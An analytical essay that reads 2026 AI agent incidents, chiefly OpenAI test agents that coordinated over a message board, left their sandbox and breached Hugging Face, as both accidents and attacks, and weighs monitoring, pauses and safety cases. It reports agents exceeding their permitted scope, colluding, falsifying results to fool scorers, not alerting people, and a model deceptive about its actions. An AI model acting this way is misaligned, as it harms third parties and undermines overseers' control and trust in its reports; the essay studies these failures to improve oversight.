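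Johnson and Kelly proposed their framework without reporting any results from using it. They argue that merged methods ignore how organizations work, since security teams are often too small to attend all the safety team's meetings. This is plausible, and McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, agrees that the two disciplines are still poorly integrated. But links can also go out of date, and someone needs the authority to decide when the two teams want opposite things.

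Linking the safety and security arguments probably would not have prevented the Germanwings crash. The safety argument for the door would have been that the crew can get in if the pilot collapses, and the security argument that nobody can get in if the pilot refuses. These are consistent, but both depend on the pilot being trustworthy. An AI lab's arguments could also share a weakness, for example if both rely on the agent's own record of what it did. The teams should therefore also list the assumptions both arguments share and ask someone from outside to challenge them.

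## The 2026 AI agent incidents read as accidents and as attacks

OpenAI meant the AI agents in its July 2026 cybersecurity tests to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on its servers and copied private code and data. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took four more days to work out that its agents were probably responsible.

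Most of the evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August, OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. To pass, the agent must use that weakness to obtain a secret code. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

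When harm is classified by its direction, Hugging Face had a security problem because the harm came from outside, while OpenAI had a safety problem because a system it was running harmed its surroundings.

### The accident reading

The accident begins with tasks that no model had ever solved. They made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The agents' behavior resembles Reason's situational violations, in which people can't do the job within the rules. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and for many tasks that weakness did not lead to a solution.

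Several warnings came before the incident was recognised. In May, agents stuck on other impossible tasks during training had started leaving each other messages on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

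A week later the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff rebuilt the service, repaired the weaknesses they had found and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. The failure also closely resembles the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, where an engineer recognized the danger but his company didn't pass the lesson on in time.

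The incident seems closer to Perrow's "normal" accident, which is inherent in the design, than to a coincidence. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That explanation would fit the Swiss cheese model, but these conditions don't seem to have been rare. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and it launched tens of thousands of agents. The agents had a new message board within a day of the tests resuming on the rebuilt service.

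### The attack reading

Someone who saw only Hugging Face's records would probably have concluded that a capable group had deliberately chosen the company. In a sense that would have been correct, because the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might store material about the tests and looked for ways in.

The agents were also persistent. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about. An ordinary fault would have stayed repaired after that, but agents had found another route by 8 July.

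The coordination between agents is the hardest part to describe as an accident. Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 transcripts that METR picked at random came from agents whose work traced back to it. Some agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but help the others. On the morning of 11 July, one agent managed to read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Hundreds of agents used this one discovery, whereas in the earlier tank example an agent has to find a gap for itself before it can repeat the trick.

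Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other agent refused to take part. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

High-reliability organizations let anyone halt operations, and the agents developed something similar among themselves. One agent asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people), and the first agent obeyed. But the agents controlled the veto themselves, and they used such rules mainly to keep their own project running smoothly.

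### Facts that need both readings

Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the intrusion, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). He thought it was finding out what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously. In Reason's terms, this was a violation rather than sabotage. The accident reading better explains the absence of malice, but a company that prepared only for careless behaviour would not have expected 700 agents to divide up the work.

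METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how ExploitGym scored them, which is an odder goal than ordinary cheating. It had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the scoring program. This was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, while about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

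Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have had full marks without attacking Hugging Face. A threat model that assumed only that the agents would do whatever raised their scores would have predicted cheating, but not this attack. Leveson's idea of a wrong process model helps explain the attack. Analysts need to ask what an agent believes about its scoring as well as how the scoring works.

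OpenAI's account of the training also has to be read as describing both an accident and an attack. Its researchers found that, during part of one training run, the model increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch. Probing had sometimes solved a task and earned a reward, which encouraged more of it. Nobody intended that, so it was an accident of training. But it produced a model that searched for gaps, and repairing one gap at a time was a poor defence against such a model.

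Better instructions might have helped a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that customers use. This favours the accident reading, because different instructions wouldn't make a determined attacker a hundred times less dangerous. The benefit is smaller for a large group of agents, though. Suppose better instructions reduced each agent's chance of starting an attack from 1% to 0.01%. With 10,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack would still be about 63%, and the others may then join in.

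### What each reading recommends

Reading the incidents as accidents leads to different remedies than reading them as attacks, and OpenAI has taken up many of both kinds. The last column of the table draws on OpenAI's technical report and on the 29 September proposals described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

| Problem | Remedy for an accident | Remedy for an attack | What OpenAI did or proposed |
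|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Remove them, or let agents report them | Expect some agents to search for gaps anyway | Disabled ExploitGym; proposed checking training tasks by AI and by hand |
| Warnings that led to no action | Study near misses and make stopping easy | Stop the agents first and investigate afterwards | Expects staff to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes |
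| A service with a route to the internet | Repair it and add a barrier | Assume that agents will defeat any single barrier | Removed the service from its test environment; added separate layers of isolation |
| Rewards for breaking limits | Correct the scoring | Withdraw the model's access | Proposed penalties for exploiting tests; shut down the research model |
| Records that agents might alter | Check them against other instruments | Store them where agents can't change them | Proposed storage that nobody can overwrite |

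OpenAI's plan devotes much more to catching agents than to giving them a way to report an impossible task. This is unfortunate because in Anthropic's Siren test, a reporting tool reduced attempts to leave the sandbox. Agents in the July incident rarely considered alerting a person, and in some of the cases where they did, they saw no way to do so.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the attack early. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July records, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence about agents that behave as those agents did, but weaker evidence about agents that have learned what the new monitor looks for, because the recorded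 agents couldn't adapt to it. Somebody also has to stop the run in response to an alert, and nobody did so after the alert of 27 June.

### The pauses

OpenAI had paused a model before it connected its agents to Hugging Face. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew employees' access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. These steps are close to what a precursor programme should do.

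After the attack, OpenAI went further and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August it paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run and much of the work on its Astra models stayed on hold until their environments met stricter standards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company wanted to take the time needed to meet its own standards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

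On 20 September, another agent got onto the internet during training, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Days later, in what it treated as a separate case, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

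A pause is a good remedy for a known fault, because the fault doesn't get worse while engineers repair it. It also stops an attack in progress. But it doesn't change what a model has already learned, and the September incident shows that the August pause left some routes out open. Detection had improved, however. In July, more than 11 days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to them. In September, the alert took 15 minutes, but the automatic stop then failed.

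### Safety cases

On 29 September OpenAI also endorsed safety cases for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, during reinforcement learning, and does not cover later use inside or outside the company.

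The company did not promise to stop every run that lacked a complete safety case. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz thought the full proposal would be a very large improvement on current practice but was not sure it would be enough. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It also said frontier training should have no live internet access.

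A safety case could have helped on 7 July, depending on what OpenAI had to show. OpenAI could have truthfully argued that the tests could resume because it had repaired the known weaknesses, and the attack would still have happened. A better case would have required evidence that capable agents had tried and failed to escape the rebuilt system, and an explanation of why agents had started a message board.

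OpenAI now collects some of the first kind of evidence by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents it has isolated them from. This test is sensible, but the models may all miss the same routes, and a later model may find them.

### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, and dates the earliest cases to April.

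The accident reading explains more of this case than of OpenAI's. These three breaches, and a fourth that Anthropic found later, all happened in the outside partner's tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. This suggests a common cause in the set-up. A model's task in a cybersecurity test is to break into systems, so without a barrier between the test and the internet, it could reach a real victim while doing its assigned work.

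Correcting the configuration is therefore the obvious remedy, though an incomplete one. With a less capable model, the same mistake might have led only to clumsy, unsuccessful attempts to break into systems on the internet. A developer that treats its models as possible attackers would also check the connection from outside before each test, rather than trusting the partner's description. Late detection is a problem whether the incidents are read as accidents or as attacks, and Anthropic found the breaches by searching old records months after the first one.

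### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute reported a smaller case from its own cybersecurity testing, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* names the models as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies trained these models, so a mistake in one company's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

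About 8% of the runs included such an action. Because there were so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, and it applies only to tests like these.

The 19 actions also occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been spread at random, they would have affected about 18. On the accident reading, a few badly designed tasks would explain this, much as a few badly placed signals accounted for many of the drivers' errors on British railways. On the attack reading, an agent that takes one such action goes on to take more. The institute could test these explanations by repeating the same tasks many times. If the actions keep occurring on the same tasks, it should repair those tasks. If they occur on different tasks each time, but still several to a run, the agent's persistence is the more likely cause.

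### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI responded. The investigators couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

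The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long. They estimate that these covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing part of the agent's work. A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Much of the attack died down then, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. The damage might have been greater if the agents that stopped had continued.

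The records are not entirely reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer, but METR couldn't rule out more sophisticated ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. METR and OpenAI may be describing different logs, but someone should find out, because a safety case would depend on those records.

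METR also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, because reading everything by hand in six days was impossible. The GPT-5.6 Sol assistants made mistakes that the investigators discovered only later, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that the assistants lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Using another developer's models for part of the work would have been a partial check, since they might have missed different things.

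As a result, much of the attack reading rests on METR's transcripts, while the missed warnings and faulty training rewards in the accident reading rest almost entirely on OpenAI's account of itself. OpenAI is also the source for the October replay and the new safeguards in November. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate root causes as well, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would fix the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
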